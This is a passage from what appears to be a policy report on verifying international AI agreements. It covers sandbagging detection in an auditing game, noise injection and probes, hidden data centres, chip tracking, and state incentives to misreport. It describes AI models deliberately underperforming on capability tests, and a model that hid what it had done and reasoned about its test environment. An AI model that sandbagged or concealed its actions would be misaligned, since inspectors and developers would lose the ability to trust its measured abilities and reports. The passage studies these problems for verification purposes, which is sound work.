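| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

Before they could train the models, the auditors judged only one in five of them correctly. They suspected all three honest models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", although Cedar was sandbagging. Its wrong answers looked like a weaker model's ordinary mistakes, so the auditors didn't find them suspicious. Yew, one of the honest models, was a copy of their trusted comparison model, padded to look larger. The auditors expected a model of that apparent size to do better and mistook its real limits for sandbagging. A state whose AI was weaker than its rivals believed could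 face the same suspicion, much as Iraq did in 2002.

Training let the auditors correctly identify Cedar as sandbagging and Maple as not sandbagging, but they misjudged Oak and got two of the five models right. They had no time to train Oak on hacking tasks, and training it on other tasks did not bring out the ability it was hiding. Taylor and colleagues later found that a single correct demonstration of a hacking task would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

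The result is better evidence that detection can fail than of how often it fails, because it comes from one team of auditors and two sandbagging models built from the same base model. The auditors probably overstated their confidence, since the rules counted a sandbagger as caught only if they were at least 90 per cent confident. In an easier practice game, they had caught one of two sandbagging models and accused no honest ones. Taylor and colleagues note that the red team built the underperformance in directly, as a dishonest developer might, which could make it harder to spot than sandbagging that arises by accident.

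### Measuring a capability without proving deceit

Training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored both models' full performance on that task. But similar training also raised Baobab's score on a set of difficult science questions by 10 points, although Baobab was not sandbagging. An auditor who sees a score rise after training therefore cannot tell whether the model had been sandbagging or the testers had failed to draw out its full ability. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it.

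To check a limit on capability, inspectors need to know what a model can do, and they can learn that without finding out why it scored low on an earlier test. They would need the reason only to accuse someone of a false declaration.

The agreement would have to say how much training inspectors may do, because enough training would teach the model something new. Training raised Oak's score by 35 points, but the model had been underperforming by only about 13. A state could object that its model had complied until the inspectors trained it. The inspectors could answer that if training on one example produces the ability, the state could do the same just as easily after they left, and so achieve breakout quickly.

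Training also has limits. The auditors used demonstrations from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4. Inspectors testing the most capable model in the world would have no stronger model to provide them, and for open-ended work such as research it may be impossible to write a perfect example. For weapons-related tasks, the example could be dangerous. A model that recognised what was happening might also perform well during the training and then underperform again elsewhere.

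### Other signs of sandbagging

A sign that a model is holding back would at least tell inspectors where to look harder. Doctors who suspect a patient of feigning memory loss use multiple-choice tests, because someone who does not know the answers will score close to chance. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives about 25 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 4.3. A score of 10 would be about 3.5 standard deviations too low, so the patient must know many of the answers and be avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* tried this method on small AI models told to underperform. The models did not fall below chance in the expected way, because they tended to favour answers in a particular position, whatever the question.

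Another method adds random noise to a model's weights. This normally makes a model worse, but it can disrupt whatever is suppressing a hidden ability. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) called the resulting improvement a reliable signal of sandbagging across models. When Taylor and colleagues tried a version of the method on Cedar and Oak, the best scores with noise were on average 9 per cent higher than normal on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 4 per cent higher on tasks where they were not. The ranges overlapped too much to distinguish sandbagging from its absence.

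Probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, did better. They pointed to Cedar before any training, but the red team's harmless oddities also triggered them, and the auditors did not trust the results enough to act on them. Reviewing the field, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that such probes vary from model to model and are poor at recognising kinds of deception they were not built for. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) warns that someone could use its explanation of how sandbagging works inside a model to train sandbagging that resists detection.

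### A developer's choice or a model's own behaviour

A developer that wants a low score is working against the inspectors, and it controls most of what they see. It can pick a weak harness, hold back on elicitation or train its model to underperform. But at least a few of its staff know when it does this, and their records and testimony could expose the deception, as they could expose a hidden laboratory.

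A model that underperforms on its own initiative deceives its developer as well as the inspectors. The developer would then have much the same interest as the inspectors in finding out, at least if it feared losing control of its own system. There is less public evidence of this kind of sandbagging. The misconduct METR described in GPT-5.6 Sol was mostly aimed at getting higher scores or hiding what the model had done. METR was somewhat reassured by how easy the misconduct was to see, and would worry more if later models behaved better, because they might only have learned to avoid detection. METR also found that the model was well aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment, which a model would probably need to do to sandbag without instructions.

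A model can also underperform by accident. Taylor and colleagues mention shallow attempts to remove a dangerous ability, which may only stop the model from showing it. This could easily happen under an agreement if a government ordered a developer to remove a banned capability and the developer trained the model until it failed the test. Both might then sincerely declare that the capability was gone. If inspectors brought it back with a little training, the declaration would be incorrect, but nobody would have lied. The agreement would need a way to correct such a declaration without treating it as cheating.

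### What inspectors would need, and why a rival would refuse

Today's outside testers work with much less access than inspectors would need. OpenAI gave METR remote access to GPT-5.6 Sol and let it read the model's unedited reasoning, but METR had to sign a confidentiality agreement and get the report approved by OpenAI's lawyers. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that nobody should treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information. METR thinks that checking whether a model is learning to evade monitoring would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

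A developer that wants to know the worst its model could do can test it more thoroughly. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI, before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss model, trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. METR, one of the outside reviewers of the method, reports that OpenAI adopted 9 of its 17 recommendations and explained why it rejected the others (METR, 2025). This is reasonable when a company is checking its own product, but an inspector could not let the inspected party choose which checks to run.

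*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous verification that can withstand deception. Fortune (2026) compares the lowest level to the outside tests that AI companies already allow. A treaty would need a level near the top. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification, whereas the red team that beat the British auditors had at most four people.

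Repeating the tests with independent teams would also help inspectors. If each of three teams had an even chance of bringing out a hidden ability, all three would miss it only one time in eight. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because teams that used the same methods would tend to miss the same things. Repetition works less well for detecting deceit, because each extra team adds another chance of a false alarm. If each team wrongly accused an honest model one time in ten, the chance of at least one false accusation from three teams would be 27 per cent.

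These tests are easiest if the inspectors hold the model's weights, but the state being tested has strong reasons to refuse. The trade-off between transparency and security is severe here because anyone who copies the weights has the model, whereas inspectors can weigh plutonium without taking any. Training that reveals a hidden ability also creates a version of the model that displays it, and the results would show a rival state what the system could do in a conflict.

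Nuclear inspectors could often use physical measurements to get around this problem. Under the INF Treaty, they distinguished banned Soviet missiles from permitted ones by their neutron emissions. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI has no comparable method whose results experts on all sides would accept. *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, Help Net Security's report on their paper, suggests that states start by agreeing on what to share, including weights, code, training data and logs, with protections so that nobody has to hand over everything.

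*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) looks for ways to check a model without letting it leave its owner's control. Secure chips or small computing clusters that both sides had vetted could confirm which model was running and what it scored. Much of this technology does not yet exist or has not been tested against a determined opponent. Even if it worked, it would suit a fixed test better than elicitation, in which testers try to bring out a hidden ability. For a fixed test, the hardware could be set to report only whether the score was above the limit. Elicitation requires testers to read the model's answers, change their approach and try again, and they learn more about the model with each attempt.

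Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews the measures closest to ready, though how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. An engineer who had trained a model to fail capability tests could disclose this, as Vladimir Pasechnik disclosed the Soviet biological weapons programme. If the model was sandbagging without having been trained to, perhaps no one at the laboratory would know.

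## Hidden data centres and unreleased models

Inspectors can test a model only if they know it exists. A state that wanted to avoid capability tests could train a model in an undeclared data centre, or conceal one that a developer had trained but never released. Training a model takes thousands of specialised chips, even in secret, so most proposals for AI agreements concentrate on finding and tracking them. Once trained, a model is easier to hide because keeping it requires little more than file storage.

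### Chips as the counterpart of uranium

Developers make AI models from data, algorithms and compute. In the 2025 Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider compute the easiest of these to control. Data and algorithms are information, and a state can hardly prove that it has not copied them, whereas inspectors can count chips and few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one Dutch firm (ASML) builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, one Taiwanese firm (TSMC) makes almost all of those chips, and three firms supply the fast memory they need. Nuclear safeguards track uranium and plutonium for similar reasons. A nuclear weapon needs one or the other, and producing either usually takes a large plant.

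The comparison with nuclear material fails for trained models. Removing a kilogram of plutonium from a store leaves the store a kilogram short, but copying a model leaves the original in place. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a drive the size of a wallet. Counting chips can therefore limit what a state trains from now on, but it cannot show which models the state already has.

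Chips also have many legitimate uses. The same chip can be used to train a model, answer customers' questions or simulate the weather, and its location does not show which. An inspector who finds a hall of AI chips therefore still has to learn what they have been computing, whereas finding weapon-grade uranium in a country that declared none is enough to establish a violation.

Inspectors could try to detect undeclared training runs by estimating how much computing a data centre could have done, subtracting the work its owner declared, and examining the remainder, much as the IAEA examines nuclear material unaccounted for. As with nuclear material, errors in the accounts would matter. If 100,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they perform about 1.3 × 10^27 in a year. An 8 per cent error could therefore hide a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a size that several existing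 and proposed rules single out.

### How many chips a secret training run needs

Suppose that a state wants to carry out a run of that size in a hidden data centre in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, with chips that work at the same rate. It needs

chips = 10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000

If each chip draws 1.4 kW, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the site needs about 40 MW. Published figures for the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, are close to 1.4 kW. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives about 6 MW for 5,000 H100s, or 1.2 kW each. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives about 150 MW for 100,000, or 1.5 kW each.

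The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium has stayed at 8 kg for decades, but the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling as developers find better methods. A common estimate is a threefold drop each year. At that rate, the same result would take a ninth of the compute after two years, or about 3,200 chips and 4.5 MW.

A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given performance halved roughly every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about five to fourteen months. Over two years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 28 at the fast end of that range and about 3 at the slow end.

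| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips after two years | Power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| 1.8-fold (halving every 14 months) | 8,900 | 12.5 MW |
| 3-fold | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| 5.3-fold (halving every 5 months) | 1,030 | 1.4 MW |

Progress has also come in jumps. According to Ho and colleagues, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold. An agreement that lowered its limits each year at the average rate would be too lax after such a jump. A small secret project might improve more slowly than average, though, because it would have few spare chips for experiments and could not discuss its work with outsiders. It would also be reproducing a two-year-old capability. Developers with more chips would have applied the same improved methods to larger models, so a state that fears only the most advanced systems has less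 reason to worry about the secret project.

### Searching for a secret site

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from being misused, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. They conclude that as the compute needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips becomes impossible before the other two tasks do. Monitored chips stay monitored however few a violation requires, but hidden sites can be smaller. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are more such buildings to check.

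Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, mainly by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. The 40 MW site in the example would be visible unless its owner disguised it. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a site below 10 MW could produce the same result after about fifteen months.

A state might not have to wait that long, because it can divide a training run among several places. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* supposes that spreading a run on 100,000 H100s over 20 sites might cost 30 per cent more than using one site, which a government could easily afford. With the same penalty, the example would need about 37,600 chips. Eight sites could hold 4,700 each and draw 6.6 MW apiece, which is below the level that satellites can reliably detect. The 30 per cent is an illustration, since nobody has publicly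 reported a run of this size spread so widely. But developers have already trained large models across several data centres, and Harack and colleagues also assume that dividing the work will cost little.

Electricity consumption is weak evidence of a hidden data centre at this scale. A 6 MW site uses about as much power as 5,500 American homes, and around 500 data centres worldwide already exceed 10 MW. A state could also use a power source that outsiders do not monitor, such as a naval reactor.

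Teague and colleagues think that a state could power and cool a hidden data centre of 100,000 chips on the seabed but would struggle to maintain it. When Meta trained a version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Technicians often fix such faults by unplugging or cleaning a part, which they cannot do inside a sealed capsule. A state could install many spare parts instead, but that would be expensive and slow. It would also need shipyards that can build pressure hulls, and one of the perhaps 20 to 30 ships that can lay the power cable, most of which broadcast their positions. Once the capsules were running, their heat would be hard to detect except in shallow, calm water. Teague and colleagues consider an underground site, or one disguised as a factory, more likely than one at sea; North Korea, for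 example, hid its first known centrifuge plant in a factory.

Company records and other open sources reveal more than satellite images do. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that there are 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it has located sites that hold 15 per cent of them and traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming owners, and about 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch was looking for large sites, so a government with intelligence services would do better. But the 29,000 chips in the example are less than 1 per cent of those Epoch could not trace to a named company.

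### Tracking chips from the factory

If inspectors cannot count on finding a hidden data centre, they can try to keep chips from reaching it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recommends this approach. Inspectors would record each advanced chip as it left the factory and track it to a monitored data centre, where cameras and visits would confirm that it stayed. They would also need to visit far fewer sensitive sites than if they had to inspect every data centre, since more than 80 per cent of data-centre power goes to work other than AI.

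MIRI's researchers think that superhuman AI built with present methods could lead to human extinction. Their paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The coalition would have to approve and monitor any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site.

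With limits this low, missing even a few hundred chips could matter. At the rate used in the example, 16 chips would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. But 290 hidden chips could reach 10^24 in 100 days, drawing only 0.4 MW. If training methods improved threefold a year, then after two years 32 chips could produce the same result in the same time. That is two of the 16-chip groups the agreement would leave unmonitored. Scher and colleagues accept that continued progress would eventually make ordinary home computers dangerous, and that monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible. They therefore propose to restrict research into better training methods as well.

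Restrictions on AI research are even harder to verify than restrictions on chips. Proponents would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, and they expect this to be manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms, including some for detecting covert projects. However, a new training method can fit in an email, and a researcher can work on one without any equipment that an inspector would recognise.

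The weakest point of MIRI's plan for chips is the stock that already exists. Tracking new chips would miss those sold before the register began, and Scher and colleagues warn that each side will assume the other is hiding some. They propose looking for these chips through sales records, power data, intelligence and short-notice inspections, which brings back part of the search that MIRI hoped to avoid. The problem should shrink as old chips wear out, but until then each one becomes more useful as compute requirements fall. Scher and colleagues also concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

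### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues have the more modest aim of verifying compliance with rules on using thousands of chips for several months, and they leave governments to decide what the rules should be. They propose six largely independent sources of evidence.

| Source of evidence | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip signs a record of what it computed | Hackers have repeatedly broken such features |
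| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides sample the data passing between chips | The best versions need redesigned equipment |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether the declared work accounts for the chips' activity | Imprecise, and the methods are unfinished |
| Whistleblowers | Staff can report violations confidentially, perhaps for a reward | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
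| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | States spy on each other, as they do already | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

They assume that a violator will choose whichever part of the system is least likely to catch it. If inspectors would detect the misuse of declared chips 95 per cent of the time but a hidden cluster only 30 per cent of the time, the violator will build the hidden cluster, and the whole system has roughly a 30 per cent chance of catching it. Extra sensors in declared data centres would not raise that chance.

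Searches for hidden clusters are the part of verification most likely to fail. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and inspections of suspect sites as supplements, because a careful state could evade both. They put more trust in tracking chips from the factory, in information from people, and in chips or servers designed to stop working without regular permission. A state that hid chips of this last kind could not use them for long. But someone would first have to design them, secure them against a government that possesses them, and replace millions of existing chips. The security record so far is discouraging, with Intel counting 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in the hardware that it and its competitor AMD make for this sort of protection.

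Large AI projects involve many people who could report a violation. The public credits list 287 contributors at OpenAI for GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's first Gemini model. A secret project might need fewer people, especially as AI systems take over more of the programming. A government could also choose people it trusts and watch them closely. The Soviet biological weapons programme kept its main secrets for years with a far larger staff.

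### Checking a secret without seeing it

Harack and colleagues are the most hopeful of the three groups. They find that states could verify some AI agreements today, such as a shared research project, and could probably verify rules on computing in data centres after a few years of serious work. They are pessimistic about verifying detailed rules for weapons and other mobile devices that contain AI, because few armed forces would accept the inspections. They add that research and preparation now would make later agreements cheaper and safer to verify.

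They reached these conclusions on deliberately unfavourable assumptions: that distributed training is cheap, that algorithms may improve rapidly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that an agreement may have to cover that work too. The last two make the trade-off between transparency and security as severe as possible. They propose a data centre that rival states would build and guard together, preferably in a neutral country. A check would have four steps.

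1. Hardware in the inspected state's own data centre turns each piece of code, data or model into a short string of characters, known as a cryptographic commitment. The string reveals nothing useful, but it would not match if anyone later altered the original.
2. The inspected state brings the originals to the shared data centre in encrypted form.
3. The shared data centre confirms that they match the strings.
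4. It runs the other side's tests, which may themselves be secret, and releases only the results.

Neither government would see the other's secrets, so the inspected state could accept much closer checks than it could from human inspectors. The same method could be used to test declared models. In a small trial, the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software, have already run safety tests using chips that keep the data hidden.

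The shared data centre is also the weakest part of the plan. It would hold the most valuable secrets of both sides, so each government might insist on being able to destroy its memory if the other tried to seize the building. Harack and colleagues admit that protecting the centre raises problems with "no publicly-known robust solutions", and they say AI verification depends heavily on whether anyone can build such a centre.

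Even a perfect verification system would cover only what a state submitted to it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a related method of recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world so that an inspector can later check it against the owner's account. The paper explicitly does not address undeclared compute. To find hidden sites, Harack and colleagues would rely largely on satellites and spies. They note that a government that discovers a violation may keep quiet because revealing the evidence would expose its source.

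The location of the chips is itself sensitive, as Iran's experience with its declared enrichment plants suggests. Harack and colleagues propose data centres in movable containers, which inspectors would seal and monitor without knowing exactly where they were. Baker and colleagues worry less about disclosing locations, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

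### Smuggled chips and disputed claims

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and attempts to evade these limits are the closest thing to a test of chip tracking. In 2025 a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling. Prosecutors said that he and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. At the price Scher and colleagues give for an H100, that would be about 5,000 chips, enough for one of the small clusters that worry MIRI.

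The guilty plea is good evidence that smugglers could handle chips in such numbers. It does not show how many arrived or who used them, and the authorities seized some. The case also concerned American export law, which China has never agreed to, so a Chinese buyer would not have been breaking an arms-control promise. If both governments had signed an agreement, China's customs officers would be expected to help stop smuggling, although a government that wanted hidden chips might tell them not to. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a register of chip locations but only two include measures to detect illegal trade.

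Claims about how much compute a developer used are harder to settle. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, said in December 2024 that the final training of its V3 model had taken about 2.79 million hours of work by Nvidia H800s, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Outsiders can check whether this is plausible. The compute needed to train a language model is roughly six times the number of parameters it uses at each step multiplied by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, so

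6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Spread over 2.79 million GPU-hours, that total is about 3.3 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip, a reasonable rate for an H800. The total is also consistent with the estimate of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues quote for R1, a later model that DeepSeek built on V3.

The arithmetic supports the claim's accuracy, assuming DeepSeek described its model and data truthfully, but cannot show that the claim was complete. DeepSeek said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Some analysts estimated that the company had access to about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, many times the 2,048 it reported using for V3, and an American official alleged in 2025 that these included banned H100s. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. The published figures for a single training run don't help determine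 whether the allegation is true.

### Models that stay inside the laboratory

A model that its developer has trained but not released is an undisclosed capability, whether or not an agreement requires a report.

Developers have ordinary reasons for keeping models back, such as safety tests, cost or a planned launch. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so for seven months its public products were less capable than its best model. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, seven months of progress is equivalent to nearly doubling compute. In July 2025 the company announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and that it did not plan to release anything so capable at mathematics for many months. Outsiders learned of the model because OpenAI chose to announce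 it, which a government laboratory trying to conceal its progress would have had no reason to do.

An inspector looking for an unreleased model would have to reconstruct past activity, as the IAEA did in South Africa, but training leaves no residue like depleted uranium to measure. The 100-day run in the example would use about 97 GWh of electricity, which should appear in a power company's accounts, but those accounts would not show what the chips had been doing. The inspector might learn that from logs, if nobody had deleted or altered them, or from the people who worked on the model.

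Agreements that limit training work best before anyone has trained the model they are meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues argue that once a dangerous model exists, an agreement must also control its use, which takes far less compute than training and requires more intrusive monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests confining the weights to a few guarded data centres, but it warns that security good enough to stop the most capable states could take many years to develop. This arrangement would also have to prevent the owner from copying the weights before they were confined.

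### What developers have to report

Current law gives governments some information about unreleased models. In California, a law in force since January 2026 covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. They don't have to publish a report on a new model until they make it available to others. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for months without telling the public that it exists.

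The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has reached or will reach it. But the Act is aimed at models that companies put on the European market, and it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. In the United States, a 2023 order by President Biden required companies to report large training runs and the location of large computing clusters to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

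These rules could supply some of the records an arms-control declaration would need. A company that had already reported a model to a regulator would also find it harder to deny later that the model existed. But the reports go to the authorities of one state or of the EU, which don't have to share them with a rival state. They also come from companies, while the models that would matter most to an agreement might belong to an army or an intelligence agency.

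## Whether the nuclear incentives to misreport apply to AI

A state that can hide an AI model still needs a reason to do it. The nuclear, naval and biological cases show six such reasons, and each has a possible counterpart in AI.

| Reason to misreport | Case that shows it | Possible counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Escaping a limit | Germany's battleships | A model that scores above a banned level |
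| Avoiding sabotage or attack | Iran's newest enrichment plant | A data centre at a secret location |
| Keeping a lead or a secret method | American submarine tracking | A better way of training models |
| Surprise in war | China's army in Korea in 1950 | Unknown flaws in an enemy's software |
| Keeping an option open | Iran after 2003, as Albright and his co-authors see it | A stored copy of a banned model |
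| Fear of what inspectors would learn | Iraq's presidential sites | Military or commercial work on the same chips |

### Escaping a limit

Germany understated the weight of its battleships because it wanted heavier ships than its agreements allowed. A state would have the same reason to understate an AI model's capabilities if a model above the limit were worth much more to it than one below.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) covers what could happen if states raced to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work. In one chapter, Fearon, who wrote the bargaining theory of war, argues that AGI would give its owner little power over a nuclear-armed rival, because the rival could answer any serious threat with a nuclear one. AGI's main military effect may be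 to make a country's arms industry more efficient. That would take time, because someone would still have to build the weapons and train people to use them, and a state could hardly hide an arms industry that had become far more productive. If Fearon is right, a secret AI model would be worth less to a violator than a secret bomb.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the opposite assumption, that the first state to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) would gain a decisive military advantage. They still think a state would comply with a ban if it expected its rival to comply. A race could lead to war, the state might lose control of the system, and whoever controlled it could overthrow democracy at home. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and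 a state that holds back alone gets 0. If p is the probability that the rival complies, a state should comply when

10p ≥ 2p + (1 − p)

This is true whenever p is at least one in nine, so even weak verification could be enough. But the result depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If that were 9, a state would need to be 50 per cent sure that its rival was complying. If it were more than 10, the state would cheat even if it were certain of this.

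That last case is the prisoner's dilemma. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* (2026), thinks the United States and China are in something like it. Each must assume the other could cheat on a slowdown, so neither slows down. Kluth quotes President Trump's remark that "Whoever wins AI wins", which suggests at least one leader puts a high value on racing alone.

Vaynman and Volpe say the temptation to cheat stays low if no state can keep a secret lead for long and such a lead doesn't bring a large advantage. They assume that both conditions hold because they expect the major powers to reach each new level of AI at nearly the same time. They concede that if one state came to expect a lasting lead, it might not accept any agreement.

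### Surprise, secret methods and options

China hid its army in Korea because the Americans could have bombed it on the road. Some AI capabilities are just as vulnerable once an enemy knows about them. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) describes Anthropic's April 2026 disclosure that its unreleased Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. One of them was 27 years old. Each flaw loses its military value once the software's maker repairs it, so an army that planned to use one would keep it secret.

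But a model that finds thousands of software flaws can find replacements for those that defenders fix. By Green and Long's reasoning, a government with such a model could reveal that it exists and hide only the flaws. Anthropic revealed its model and gave selected defenders early access. An intelligence agency might prefer to hide the model too, because news of it would prompt enemies to search their own software for flaws.

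The same reasoning applies to an AI system that helps to find and destroy a rival's nuclear missiles. Fearon lists precautions the rival could take, such as using decoys, moving missiles randomly and cutting its command systems off from outside networks, so a state planning such an attack would want to look weak until it was ready, as in Slantchev's model. Fearon doubts the attack would work, partly because nobody could test it under real conditions, but a government that disagreed would still have a reason to hide its progress.

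Governments and companies want to protect secret methods in AI at least as much as the United States wanted to protect its methods of tracking submarines. This does not always require a false declaration, because a developer can report what a model does without explaining how it was trained, much as the United States let the Soviet Union know that stealth aircraft worked without revealing how. Releasing the model is riskier, because rivals can train their own models on its answers. Dodge and Hochberg think that DeepSeek almost certainly did this with Western models. A developer with a large lead therefore has a reason not to release its best model, and if an agreement required it to describe its training methods, it would have a reason to leave something out.

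A state needs less deceit to keep its options open in AI than Iran did with nuclear weapons. If Iran wanted to preserve the skills and equipment of its old weapons programme, it had to hide them. A country with an AI industry lawfully keeps the engineers, chips and models it would need. Vaynman and Volpe think that armed forces could convert civilian AI to military use in hours, whereas earlier technologies took months. They compare this with the commercial drones that fighters turned into weapons in the Nagorno-Karabakh war of 2020. Rivals would therefore get less warning of a breakout. A state would still have something to lie about if it already had a banned model, since it could destroy the declared copy and keep another with almost no effort or expense.

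### Whether AI belongs in the dead zone

Iraq blocked inspectors from sites where they could have learned how Saddam Hussein's guards protected him. Vaynman and Volpe describe a "dead zone" of technologies that are widely integrated and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Inspecting these technologies could expose secrets across much of a country's economy and armed forces. To check what a general-purpose model is for, inspectors might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it, any of which could reveal military weaknesses or trade secrets. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe conclude that for such models the security risks of openness will always outweigh the benefits of restraint.

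They also expect AI to make other weapons harder to control. Warships are easy to recognise partly because they have to house a crew. A state could put missile launchers on an AI-guided cargo ship without crew quarters, and from outside it would look like any other freighter. Technologies that states have managed to limit could then move into the dead zone too.

Katzke and Futerman accept this for AI in general but not for superintelligence. In their view, a project to build it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see and which look different from most civilian computing. No economy would depend on a system that did not yet exist. States could also avoid training it in the buildings that run AI for their armed forces, so inspectors would see little else of military value. On these assumptions, the project would be easy to distinguish and not widely integrated, like long-range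 missiles in the 1970s.

Their assumptions are already becoming less reliable. They acknowledge that better training methods, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder, and both are developing. A more basic difficulty is that the companies most likely to build superintelligence also train general-purpose models for sale, using the same chips and staff for both. A government could order them to separate the two kinds of work, but until it does, an inspector looking for the dangerous project would have to examine the commercial one.

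Vaynman and Volpe also think that political decisions could move some military AI out of the dead zone, for example by requiring it to run on separate hardware. Their precedent is the missile silo. Governments built silos to protect missiles, but silos also made the missiles easy to tell from space rockets.

### The threat of sabotage

Iran's newest enrichment plant apparently survived two wars because its attackers did not know where it was. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state making a bid for AI dominance would face similar attacks. Its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks at first, then strike its data centres if those failed. They liken this to nuclear deterrence, because the fear of sabotage should discourage states from trying.

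The threat of sabotage gives a leading state a reason to hide its progress, because a rival can sabotage a project only if it knows about it, and is most likely to do so if it thinks the project is close to success. In another chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, lists concealment and deception among the ways to protect an AI programme from attack. He contrasts them with deliberately leaving data centres exposed to reassure rivals, an idea he takes from Hendrycks and his co-authors. A state can do little of this if it also relies heavily on concealment and deception.

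Concealment also makes honest reports less believable. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival is close to superintelligence, and the rival then declares a low score. If only one in ten states close to superintelligence would hide it, the government can lower its estimate to about 4 per cent. If nine in ten would hide it, the estimate falls only to 28 per cent. Panda and McKeon warn that governments find it harder to leave the worst case out of their plans when a technology's possible consequences are graver. A government that cannot rule out the worst case may attack a rival whose low score was honest.

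In the RAND volume, political scientist Sarah Kreps and former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage disagree about whether openness would help. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, and that a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage expects speed to make developers careless. He also warns that a state that believes its nuclear deterrent is about to fail may feel it has to strike first.

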